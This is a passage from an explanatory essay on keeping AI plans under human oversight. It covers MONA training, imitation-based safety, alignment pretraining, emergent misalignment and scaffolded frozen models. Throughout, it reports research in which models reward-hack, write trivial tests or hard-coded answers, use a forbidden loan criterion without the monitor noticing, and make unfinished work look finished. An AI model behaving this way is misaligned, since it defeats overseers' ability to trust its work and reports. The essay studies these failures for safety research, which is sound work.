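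An agent that looks only one step ahead gets a reward of −0.01 for almost every move, so it needs approval to choose between them. Farquhar and colleagues set the approval for a move to the value of the resulting position for an agent that does the task as intended, which is $1 - 0.01n$ when $n$ steps remain. With five steps to go, a useful move scores $-0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95$. A move towards blocking the camera that leaves the intended route seven steps long scores $-0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92$. The agent therefore chooses the useful move, and no later reward enters the comparison.

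With accurate approval, the one-step agent did not learn to cheat, and cheating became more common as the researchers lengthened the horizon. Good moves are only slightly better than bad ones, so noise in the approval substantially hurt performance, and the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well as the noise increased. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave strong performance without cheating. When the researchers changed the puzzle so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons became safe too. A developer outside a toy world would not know how many steps the shortest cheat takes, and would have to guess cautiously.

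The researchers also trained neural networks on the puzzle with a common RL algorithm. Two of three ordinary runs learned to cheat. They then started MONA training from a policy that already cheated every time, and it removed the cheating about as quickly as it had produced honest behaviour from scratch. This rules out the explanation that MONA agents are honest only because they never come across the trick.

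Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the contrast by checking the original team's released data, without repeating the training in full. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent cheated in none and did what its designers intended in 99.9%.

Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples to recognize intended and cheating behaviour. The agent in the best run also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly with a single random seed. An agent this weak has little opportunity to cheat, so these runs don't show whether a learned overseer would stop a capable agent from cheating.

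### Two experiments with language models

The other two experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each episode had two steps. The ordinary and MONA agents received the same feedback on each step. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step also changed how the agent behaved in the first.

In the programming task, the agent first wrote ten tests for a problem stated in plain English, then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how well they covered the problem. The agent earned a reward for code that passed its own tests, with a small penalty for length. The researchers meant this to resemble future projects, such as complex software or research, where people would have to rely partly on the AI to define success.

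Across ten random seeds, the ordinary RL agents learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, sometimes with the same right answer for every input, which made the code easy to write. These agents earned high rewards but did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agents did better on those tests, despite earning less reward.

Gemini was already so good at these problems that training had little room to improve it, so the researchers prompted it to act as a "bad programmer". They believe this subtly affected what the model tried during training. In early versions of the task, the model hardly ever attempted to cheat, and ordinary RL was as safe as MONA.

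In the loan task, the agent summarized an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, and a monitor read the summaries and penalized any reference to it. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that relied on cash flow could average

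$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

Across five seeds, the ordinary RL agents learned to use nationality without the monitor detecting it, and scored well above this level. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on each application, which made the agents' performance collapse. The MONA agents reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and the same change did not affect their performance.

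In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the results barely changed. They suspect that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality. If so, an agent can learn to conceal its reasons without any penalty for revealing them.

The MONA agents did receive rewards for results, earning points for code that passed tests and for correct loan decisions, but the method forbids passing those points back to earlier steps. Shah stated this rule in the comments as "don't propagate rewards backwards in time" and called it the paper's main focus. The experiments support that emphasis, because the ordinary agents also had step-by-step feedback and still cheated. Feedback on every step, which is what OpenAI means by process supervision, therefore did not prevent multi-step reward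 hacking.

To that extent, the evidence for the mechanism seems fairly strong, but the researchers built each task so that a two-step cheat was available and easy to measure. The tasks are therefore a poor guide to how much ability an agent that takes hundreds of steps would lose under MONA. Shah said the team had tried more realistic settings and found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step RL working on language models at the time.

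### When approval starts to depend on results

Developers who find collecting an overseer's predictions tedious might prefer to generate approval automatically. They could take the agent's step, let a frozen model finish the task from there, and use the result as the approval for that step. The agent in training then can't coordinate with its own later steps, because the frozen model takes them. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, the cheating returned, because the agent quickly learned first steps that led the frozen model to decide by nationality.

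Approval can depend on results to different degrees, and the researchers expect safety to fall as the dependence grows. In the safest version, the overseer imagines finishing the task without the agent and approves a step only if it would help. This version is also the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan. The researchers expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the step will be to an agent that continues the task, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, the agent plays out the whole episode in the real world and the overseer scores each step by the final reward, which is ordinary RL.

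Prediction markets are an intermediate case. The blog post accepts them as a source of approval, but the paper warns that they could lead an overseer to reward cheating without understanding it. Traders who noticed that a loan summary revealed the applicant's nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and might never mention that the method was forbidden.

Shah would still let the overseer see some results. For an agent that operates a computer, he would show the overseer the screen that a click immediately leads to, because this seems safe and would prevent many silly errors. It is an open question how many steps of consequences an overseer can see before the protection wears off, and the answer presumably depends on the task.

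A few months after publishing, the team compared MONA with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the original ChatGPT. People usually rate one response at a time, so RLHF already comes close to myopic optimization of human approval, and the team regards it as safer in this respect than training on the results of long tasks. Unlike RLHF, MONA can also optimize a reward from the environment over a limited number of steps. It is roughly equivalent to RLHF when that limit is one step, and it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning when the limit is the length of the episode.

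### What the method gives up

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that checked for each test case and returned the expected answer instead of solving the problem. This took only one step, so cutting off later rewards did not stop it. The only reason it was not the best available strategy in that task was that such code was long and the researchers penalized length.

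The researchers reply that single steps are easier to check and usually do less harm, provided that developers keep them small enough to evaluate. This limits the freedom that Karnofsky's scheme allows. The AI may think for five hours, but an overseer must be able to judge its final output. An overseer can probably judge an email, but probably not a hundred thousand lines of code. The researchers concede that the safe step size could severely constrain AIs with strongly superhuman abilities, and nobody knows how severely.

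A commenter on the blog post worried that an agent trained this way would learn to impress its judges without being useful. Shah thought this unlikely for agents weaker than their overseers. Suppose the task is to book a table, and an inattentive overseer approves of clicking "Menu". The agent would then earn approval by going back, and the overseer, who can see the history, is unlikely to repeat the error. The agent would sometimes waste a click. Shah's answer does not extend to agents much stronger than their overseers, the kind MONA is meant for.

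The method also gives up good strategies that an overseer would not foresee. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, top players at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move beforehand. Rejecting it would have been a pure loss, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. In a business or a laboratory, a baffling step with an excellent measured result might be a discovery or a cheat, and the people in charge may be unable to tell which.

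For this reason Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They judged that developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did serious harm, and advised improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable and the monitor might miss some. They warned that training a capable agent by ordinary RL against such a monitor can teach it to avoid detection rather than to behave well.

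Even perfect optimization of the MONA objective guarantees little about a whole sequence of steps. A harmful plan might consist of steps that each look best to the overseer. An agent might also have developed its own goals and choose a step now that commits its future self to pursuing them. Training gives it no reason to do this, but the researchers consider the worry reasonable.

### The same rule without reinforcement learning

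MONA changes how RL assigns credit, so it has the most effect when the ability to plan comes from RL. A frozen model in a scaffold receives no later reward for MONA to cut off. If earlier RL taught the model to write easy tests, it will keep proposing them once frozen, and the overseer can only refuse them. Developers can also select multi-step strategies by outcome without changing the weights, by trying many prompts and retry rules and keeping whichever gives the best final score. MONA would not prevent this.

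One reader asked why developers should train an agent when a frozen overseer model could choose the actions. Shah answered that if it were that easy, someone would already have deployed such a product. The reader had already suggested that MONA would be worth using where training produces better proposals than the overseer could have thought of. The two language model experiments give this some support, since the MONA agents improved on the true measure of success during training. Some of that improvement came from feedback that did not come from an overseer, such as whether the code ran.

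When a model learns by imitation, the overseer only selects the examples. If the overseer approves each example in advance, no later reward affects any step, so developers get the protection without a special training method. In the apple game, agents that copied a demonstrator and learned from feedback they could not corrupt tampered in 8% of episodes, close to the 6% for the agent that learned from protected rewards.

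The protection disappears if developers select whole episodes because they succeeded. Training on successes and discarding failures has the same form as an RL update that weights every step of a success 1 and every step of a failure 0. A dishonest email from step 3 would go into the training data along with the cheap lasers from step 7. Robo-Harness K1's developers also started from successful episodes, then filtered out rejected tool calls. An overseer who wants the benefit of Karnofsky's rule would have to judge each step without knowing how its episode ended.

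Imitation can also produce long plans that no overseer rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a language model learns to write coherent paragraphs even though its training scores one token at a time. A model trained on human text can carry out a multi-step project in the same way, because the people who wrote the text were planning ahead.

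## The view that safety comes from imitating people

A model that learned to plan lidar projects from what engineers write should also make the mistakes engineers make, such as misreading a patent or forgetting the cost of a lens. An overseer would then mostly look for these ordinary errors. On this view, supervising plans is useful quality control, but the safety comes from the model's imitation of people.

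Byrnes would mostly accept this argument if imitation made up "99.999…%" of the training and RL the rest. He would then expect the AI to plan ahead only when its means and ends were both typical of humans. He doesn't attribute this to plan supervision. If anything, he thinks such supervision conflicts with imitation, at least when the AI brainstorms for hours unseen, because training on the overseer's scores does nothing to keep that thinking human-like. He also strongly doubts that nearly pure imitation could produce an AI capable enough to transform the world.

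### Why copied abilities might come with human goals

The orthogonality thesis holds that any amount of intelligence can serve any goal. It fits a system that searches for ways to achieve its goal, since the search would work just as well with a different goal. *Where do you get your capabilities from?* argues that the thesis fails for a system that imitates people. People's actions are worth copying because people chose them to serve human purposes. For example, a model that learned to write to suppliers from real emails learned from writers who wanted good parts at a fair price and hoped to deal with the same supplier again.

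The essay calls this a "bounded breakdown" of the thesis. Swindlers also write to suppliers, and their emails serve human purposes too. A model acquires ability and goals together in pretraining, but later training can still separate them.

A model trained to imitate people can also serve as the overseer. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic had a language model judge its own answers against written principles and then trained it on those judgements. According to the essay, the model could recognize descriptions of harm and crime because it had learned from human text. An AI overseer built this way would presumably share some blind spots with the planner it checks.

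### Imitating Alice

In late 2022, Karnofsky debated a nearly pure case of imitation with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* describes a scenario in which developers pretrain a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3. The two men assume that pretraining alone gives the model the ability to do the work of a top alignment researcher. The developers then use a very small amount of RL, perhaps ten episodes, to make it act exactly as one particular researcher, Alice, would.

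Both men agreed that a fully faithful imitation of Alice should be safe. Karnofsky chose the example because it seemed close to the safe end of what developers might try. If this approach had at least a 20% chance of producing safe and powerful AI, he would think that more realistic methods might also work with some luck. At 10% or less, he would conclude that a major advance in something like interpretability was needed first.

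Soares was about 85% confident in the argument that such training leads to danger. In his account, the model first learns shallow facts, such as that Alice's favourite colour is blue or that she examines a network's neurons one by one. These facts soon stop improving its predictions. To predict what Alice does when she has decoded every neuron and must decide what it all means, the model needs habits of thought that help with almost any goal. It has to step back and work out what the goal is, gain knowledge and resources, and remove obstacles. A model without these habits would lose track of the goal, perhaps decoding the first neuron again.

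The model would also have to learn Alice's restraint, and Soares thinks human text teaches this much less thoroughly. Alice does not murder strangers to fund her research, but she wouldn't do so even if she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because murder would be a poor way to achieve that. Two theories of Alice that predict the same text get the same pretraining loss, even if one is badly wrong about what she wants.

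Once the work goes beyond anything in the training text, a model whose problem-solving habits are slightly flawed notices that it is getting nowhere and corrects them. Soares sees nothing that would correct a similar flaw in its restraint. After enough reflection, the model might settle on strange goals and start removing obstacles to them.

One could object that people constantly write about what they would never do and why. Soares partly anticipates this objection with an example in which a model might treat Alice's stated scruples as an inconsistency she will outgrow, reason slightly badly about philosophy, and conclude that she is selfish at heart. He admits that the example is implausible and offers it only to illustrate the kind of error he means.

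Karnofsky found the story possible but much less likely than Soares did. He thinks a realistic amount of training could teach an AI to avoid egregious acts, which is much easier than teaching it everything people value. He also thinks an AI could do valuable research while being dumb in many ways and not very reflective. Neither man had much evidence. Soares said his confidence came from playing both sides of an imaginary game, in which one player describes how the AI goes wrong and the other names training text that would have prevented it. The agents of 2026 don't resolve the disagreement, because developers train them with far more than ten episodes of RL.

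A later review on the same page challenges Karnofsky's side by arguing that an accurate imitation of people could be dangerous. Researchers in the training data never build nanobots that take over the world, but a decent person might think it right to do so in some extreme situation, and an accurate imitation would reach the same conclusion. The reviewer also says that plenty of people would abuse unlimited power. So Karnofsky's hope seems to depend on the imitation being somewhat inaccurate, and the reviewer doubts that any level of accuracy is both low enough to be safe and high enough to be useful.

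How well plan supervision works depends heavily on whether the drift Soares describes would appear in the proposed steps. An AI that had mistaken Alice's goals would have good reason to keep proposing what Alice would propose until a different plan served its own goals better, and until then the overseer would see good plans.

### Whose plan the model is predicting

A pretrained model can imitate many writers, and the prompt largely determines which one. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a language model as a predictor of the world. On their account, the model takes a prompt as evidence that a certain text exists and infers what sort of world and author would have produced it. They think text by humans, even rather unusual ones, is probably fairly safe to predict. They worry mainly that the model will predict the output of a dangerous AI.

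In their small example, GPT-3.5 wrote an article on the future of AI and then, asked to continue, added that "an AI writer" had written it. When they asked for the author at the top of the page instead, it gave the name Sophia. The problem grows as AIs get better, because impressive work looks more and more like the work of an AI. In chess, for example, an exceptionally strong game in 1990 almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer.

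The argument can be put as a ratio. Let $c$ be the text the user asks for, $H$ the case in which people wrote it, and $A$ the case in which a malign superintelligence already exists and produced it to deceive the reader. The model should weigh them as

$$\frac{P(A\mid c)}{P(H\mid c)}=\frac{P(c\mid A)}{P(c\mid H)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(H)}.$$

Suppose the model gives such an AI a one in a million chance of existing, and that the AI could fake whatever the user asks for, so $P(c\mid A)$ is about 1. The odds favour a human author by a thousand to one if people had a one in a thousand chance of producing the text, but they are even if that chance was only one in a million. A request for lidar that costs 10% less should therefore be fine, but a request for a finished design decades ahead of the field might not be.

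The model doesn't have to be superintelligent for this to cause harm. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a person whose advice nobody should take because they are trying their best to say what a malign superintelligence would say. But the danger depends on the model predicting well enough to reason in this way about who wrote a text, and the GPT-3.5 example is only weak evidence of that ability.

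Projects with many steps make the problem worse. Each finished step goes back into the prompt, and a year's worth of research that appears overnight is less likely to be human work than research that took a year. Even if an overseer approves every step separately, the accumulated steps could lead the model to predict that no human is writing the project.

Predictions can also change what they predict. If an overseer acts on a forecast that a plan will succeed, the forecast helps the plan succeed. Training on old text doesn't settle whether a model would account for its own influence, because the model's predictions never affected that text. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model that did account for it might favour futures that are easy to predict and that look good to the people reading the forecast. They suggest having the model predict a world in which nobody reads its output, but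 they are generally pessimistic about this approach.

### What the training text says about AIs

Developers routinely tell a model that it is an AI assistant. To imitate well, the model then has to predict what an AI assistant would do, and much of its evidence is what people have written about AIs, including novels in which an AI turns on its makers and safety papers about how that might happen.

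Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text matters in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality text, and varied only the material about AIs. One model got ordinary data. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively, about 9% of the pretraining text. Two more got the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

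The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor pursue either the developers' goals or, secretly, the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers kept the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, out of the documents to test whether any effect carried over to them.

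| Text about AIs in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that their good documents often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, whereas a model trained on filtered text may never have seen the dilemma. The advantage remained after every model went through the same finetuning and training on human-style preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the good documents only near the end of pretraining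 worked nearly as well. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

Oddly, after the later training, the model that had read extra stories of bad AIs behaved better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

The study is good evidence that models pick up expectations about AIs from text and that these expectations affect at least their answers. It is weaker evidence about plans. The models were not capable enough to work as agents, each version came from a single training run, and choosing between two written options is very different from running a project. The later training also included none of the RL that developers use to teach reasoning.

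### Could curated text replace reinforcement learning?

Roger Dearnaley (2025) makes a stronger claim for imitation in *The Best Way to Align an LLM*. He argues that RL sets a learner against a rater, and that the learner will exploit any flaw in the ratings when doing so is easier than behaving well, whereas imitation creates no such conflict. If 99% of the examples are good, he expects behaviour to be good about 99% of the time in situations like those in the data. Several imperfect AIs checking one another could then raise reliability further.

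He proposes pretraining a model on many labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, then asking it only for the good kind. He would take the rater that developers would otherwise have used for RL, turn it into a classifier that labels a large collection of episodes "good enough" or "not good enough", and train the model on the result. He believes this model would be as useful as one trained by RL, and easier to predict.

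Byrnes replied that RL might be the only way to get powerful abilities. Companies want an AI that can invent an unusual business and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Nobody has a dataset of the thoughts that go into this, and no dataset could contain an idea nobody has tried. If RL is necessary, Byrnes said, a plan to avoid it amounts to a plan not to build such AI. Dearnaley suggested that an AI adviser to chief executives could gather the missing data, but this would at best postpone the problem until the adviser existed.

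Another commenter doubted that avoiding RL would prevent the failures typical of it. Training on examples chosen because people like them could teach a model to flatter people, much as training on ratings can. An agent that starts with good values may also reinterpret them as it learns. The commenter imagined an agent that is told to make money legally and decides to hide its plans from its user, because the user would dislike its methods. This would directly defeat supervision of the agent's plans, and it could happen even if none of the training examples were dishonest.

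A third objection drew on figures from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Maini, Goyal and colleagues, the paper that had prompted Dearnaley's post. By the commenter's reading, attempts to get harmful answers out of an ordinary pretrained model worked 44.1% of the time. Safety finetuning cut this to 1.6%, but further finetuning on harmless maths problems brought it back to 38.8%. With safety material in pretraining, the figures were 28.8%, 0.7% and 23.0%. Dearnaley answered that the pretraining approach still did better at every stage. That is true, but a safeguard that mostly disappears after harmless finetuning is unreliable. More encouragingly, Tice and colleagues found that their models' better tendencies survived further harmless training. The two studies measured different things, so both findings may hold.

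Dearnaley later moderated his claim in *Claude is now alignment pretrained* (2026), where he puts the likely benefit at roughly a fivefold reduction in misaligned behaviour and says the problem is not solved. He also reports that, between the main pretraining and RL, Anthropic now trains Claude on synthetic documents, including fiction, in which the AI does the right thing in morally difficult situations. A commenter noted that Anthropic had shown the effect surviving RL for harmlessness, but not RL for helpfulness or ability. For agents that learn much of their skill from RL, it matters most whether the effect survives RL for helpfulness or ability.

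### Small finetuning sets with broad effects

A 2025 result also counts against the idea that a model behaves about as well as its examples. Betley and colleagues finetuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from an ordinary jailbreak because the finetuned model may still refuse a plainly harmful request.

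*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes others' extensions of the finding. Training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports had a similar effect. A single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest add-on that can alter a model's weights, was enough to produce it. All of these models were trained to imitate examples, without a score to maximize.

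The effect is broad but uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned. They could also use a model's internal activations before finetuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward, which suggests that some of the unevenness comes from what the model had already learned. Tice and colleagues tested whether good pretraining would help and found that their alignment documents gave no protection.

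This matters when an overseer's approved steps become training examples. In the earlier example, about 2.4% of the steps the overseer approved were bad. If those bad steps have something in common, such as a security hole the overseer can't recognize, a model trained to imitate them might repeat them and also behave differently in areas the overseer never checked. The experiments used a high proportion of bad examples, so they don't show whether 2.4% would be enough to cause this. They still give developers a reason to test a finetuned planner on much more than planning.

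### About as able as the best people

*Where do you get your capabilities from?* predicts that imitation will bring models to human ability and slightly beyond. A model can learn from all the best people at once, so it might match top humans in every field, which no single person does. The essay argues that imitation is unlikely to produce new abilities far beyond human level. It traces all ability to a search for what works, whether by people, evolution or the AI itself, and an imitator mostly inherits what earlier searches found.

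Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar limit by considering safety. They hope careful prompting can get a model to produce anything that some conceivable person or group of people could. A request for anything beyond that implies that the author must be an AI. They advise developers to write increasingly ambitious prompts, measure the quality of the results, and stop when the results stop improving, because a more ambitious request then adds risk without any benefit.

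Within this limit, the overseer's job looks manageable. Some human expert could probably have proposed any sound step the AI proposes, so some human expert could probably judge it. That expert may not be the one on duty, though. A lidar plan might combine the knowledge of an optical engineer, a patent lawyer and a semiconductor buyer, and would need a reviewer for each part. Reviewers should also expect the AI to make human errors and to misbehave in human ways, such as padding estimates or sending a supplier a misleading email. Companies have long experience of catching these problems in their staff, although staff work far more slowly than the AI.

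A company could do a lot of useful engineering this way. To make discoveries that no human team could, it would have to add RL or ask for work that people could not plausibly have written. Its overseers could then no longer assume that a plan was one a person might have made.

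## The view that safety comes from the program around an unchanging model

A company that wants more than single answers from a pretrained model can put it in a scaffold without changing its weights. On this view, safety also comes from the scaffold's program. The program stores the goals, memory and plans as text that people can read, edit or reject, and the frozen model never learns from the overseer's verdicts.

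In 2023, Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, described a general version that he calls the open agency model. He contrasts it with a unitary agent, a single system that forms plans internally and acts on them itself. In an open agency, people prompt several generative models with a goal, and the models propose different plans, most of which are never used. Independent critics help to choose a plan, and separate agents carry it out in small steps, with a budget and a schedule. Drexler would let a single agent drive a car or play a board game. He intends open agencies for jobs like building a factory or developing a drug, where he thinks merging planning, management and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks.

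Drexler divides up roles, and he allows that very capable models could fill any or all of them. A follow-up, *Role Architectures*, attributes much of the vulnerability of language models to their use as general-purpose public systems. A model with designated inputs, a limited set of actions and a task that ends has to behave well in far fewer situations.

### One cycle of the lidar project

Suppose the program asks the model for five plans to make the sensor cheaper. It sends each plan, without the conversation that produced it, back to the model in separate calls. In one call the model checks the plan for mistakes in the physics, and in another it checks for legal trouble. A person reads the plans and the criticisms, deletes a sentence from the second plan and approves that plan. The program then orders two sample lasers and records in a memory file what arrived and what it cost, and the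 next cycle starts from that file.

| Stage | What the overseer can read | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | The prompt and all five plans | The computation behind them |
| Evaluate | Every criticism | Mistakes the critics share with the planner |
| Choose | The approved plan, with edits | Consequences nobody raised |
| Execute | Each logged action and its result | Effects that the log misses |
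| Record | The whole memory file | How the model will interpret it next time |

No training signal touches any of these stages. In the notation used earlier for scaffolds, with $v_t$ for the overseer's verdict and $p_{i^*}$ for the chosen plan, one cycle is

$$p_1,\dots,p_n \sim \pi_{\bar\theta}(\,\cdot\mid f(m_t)), \qquad m_{t+1} = g(m_t,\, p_{i^*},\, v_t,\, o_t).$$

Whatever the agent learns from the cycle is therefore stored in the memory file. Someone can find a bad lesson there and delete it, which nobody can do with a habit that RL has spread across billions of weights.

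### The case for goals written in English

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), argue that this design avoids several familiar failures. In one experiment they cite, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, but it learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent, their term for a model in a scaffold, would get the instruction in English, and its model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

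They make a similar argument about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but departs from the intended one elsewhere. An RL agent that learned to open chests when keys were scarce kept collecting keys when it had more than it needed. They argue that a language agent that knows what keys are for should stop collecting them once it has enough.

Proponents of this view take a character in Smallville, a simulated town, as their main example of such an agent. A program logs each character's observations in English, then uses GPT-3.5 to judge which entries matter and to write a plan for the day. When a character called Sam Moore set out to run for office, his goal appeared in this text.

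Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that even if the model inside the agent has goals of its own, its weights don't change during use, so it could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them. This seems to overlook the possibility that a frozen model given similar prompts might work out the same scheme each time, without notes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) raise a version of this worry in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, that a hidden agent could reconstruct its situation from clues in the question it receives.

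Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also assume that nobody tells the model its outputs drive an agent. That assumption has become less realistic. Poolside, for example, trains its models inside the same scaffold it ships.

They illustrate the possible benefit with an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities to get about a 10% chance that artificial general intelligence, if built, leads to a catastrophe through misalignment. They cut two of his factors tenfold and halve another:

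$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0005.$$

Gentler cuts give 1.9%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the sizes of the cuts to illustrate their argument, so the results aren't evidence for it. When they posted the argument online, a reader noted that they hadn't discussed attacks on the underlying model. Christiano had worried about such attacks in his own scheme for combining many model calls, and his solutions had significant drawbacks.

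In a footnote, Drexler calls language agents "opaque, unitary" and doubts that they are the best starting point. A program like AutoGPT may keep readable files, but if one model proposes, approves and carries out each step, nothing independent checks the plan.

### Learning without changing the weights

Elicit objects to RL as a way of learning because it makes a simple, fixed kind of update from each example and so needs a great many. A good product manager, by contrast, can learn a lot from a single feature that few customers use by asking whether the need, the design or the implementation was at fault, and also learns what not to conclude. Elicit also points to DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose RL-trained reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Its most serious complaint is that a blind search for high scores leads to reward hacking by default.

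Elicit would prefer systems to learn by reasoning explicitly about what the evidence supports. The whole system could learn this way while the models inside it stay the same. In the lidar project, the system might record in its memory file why one supplier's quote turned out to be misleading, and an engineer could dispute the explanation before anyone relied on it.

Elicit presents this as an unsolved puzzle and expects RL to have many more successes first. It also says any replacement for RL would have to turn more computing power into better answers and find surprising solutions like AlphaGo's 37th move. It may be hard to do either with a file of written lessons.

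### A frozen model can still adapt

The main objection is that the model's behaviour can change while its weights stay constant, because the memory $m_t$ changes. If the program writes the overseer's verdicts into memory and shows them to the model, the model's next proposals depend on them. The feedback doesn't have to contain advice. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) gives a model only its past attempts and their numerical scores, and the model infers from these what a better response would look like.

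Pan, He and colleagues demonstrated the danger, which they called in-context reward hacking, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). They had the same model play both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and gave advice, the author rewrote it, and the two repeated this five times. The researchers started from 23 essays and varied how much of the history each role could see, which gave 92 sequences per model. Three people then rated each version without seeing the others in its sequence.

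With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose far above the human ratings and stayed high even as the human ratings fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric where both the judge's scores and the human ratings rose steadily. The gap between scores and ratings was smaller with GPT-4. Pan and colleagues also describe concurrent work by another group, in which a model that revised tweets to attract more engagement made them more toxic.

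The essay experiment also gives a good reason to take the easy precaution of sending plans to fresh critics, as in the lidar cycle above. A copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time, with no history, gave scores close to the human ones. When the author and judge saw different amounts of history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also became statistically insignificant. However, this evidence comes from one old model and one kind of writing.

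In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested models on tasks where they could score well only by cheating. After each failed attempt, the program showed the model its score, prompted it to reflect and let it try again. In one task, a model could score well by making unfinished work look finished. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2% of the sequences of attempts with reflection. Among the other OpenAI models tested, the rate rose from almost zero to as much as 97%, and more capable models found this method sooner. None of them edited its own reward function without further training.

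Honest work couldn't earn a high score in these tasks, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary projects. The trend with capability is still worrying, and it is the opposite of the trend in the essay experiment. This may be because better models are better both at judging essays and at finding tricks when they exist.

Newer models have the problem too. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 184 programming problems after swapping the expected answers of two tests in each. At each turn, the model saw one test its program had failed and could revise the program. Both models sometimes abandoned correct programs to satisfy a wrong test, GPT-5 on 30 problems and Claude on 57. GPT-5 often undid its mistakes after correct feedback, while Claude's errors tended to accumulate.

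The models rarely hard-coded the wrong answer. More often, they decided they had misunderstood the problem and solved a different one, which looks more like gullibility than cheating. An overseer who refuses a good lidar plan and gives a reason could likewise lead a model to decide it had misunderstood the task. The resulting plan would be readable, but it might show no sign of a scheme because the model wasn't scheming.

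Some gaming occurs without any feedback. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models with no training on the task achieved high visible scores while missing hidden safety objectives. But because the instructions are text, a program can try to repair them. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models initially exploited flaws in their instructions 50–70% of the time. Having the model criticize its own answer and then rewrite the instructions typically reduced this by more than 90%. An overseer would want to read the new instructions before using them.

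In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared methods directly to see how much freezing the weights helps. They took 32 real regulations, removed later amendments that had closed loopholes, and asked a Qwen model for strategies that would score well under the old rules. A simulator scored each strategy. Whenever the model found a loophole, the program added a rule against it. All the methods had the same number of attempts.

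| Method | Known loopholes rediscovered |
|---|---|
| Frozen model, with the growing list of rules in its prompt | 42.8% |
| Frozen model, many independent attempts | 53.8% |
| RL | 61.3% |

The frozen model found at least two-thirds as many of the known loopholes as RL did, and it found more without the feedback than with it. But RL could exploit the loopholes it found to a much greater degree. In a social media simulation, RL's best score was about 25 times that of the frozen model with feedback. On this evidence, freezing the weights gives partial protection.

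One safety advantage of in-context learning is that people can undo it by clearing the memory or keeping verdicts out of the planner's prompt. But the agent then repeats mistakes it could have avoided. This precaution is in tension with Elicit's hope for a system that learns from experience, because a record of what worked often also shows what the overseer let through.

### A guard that only predicts

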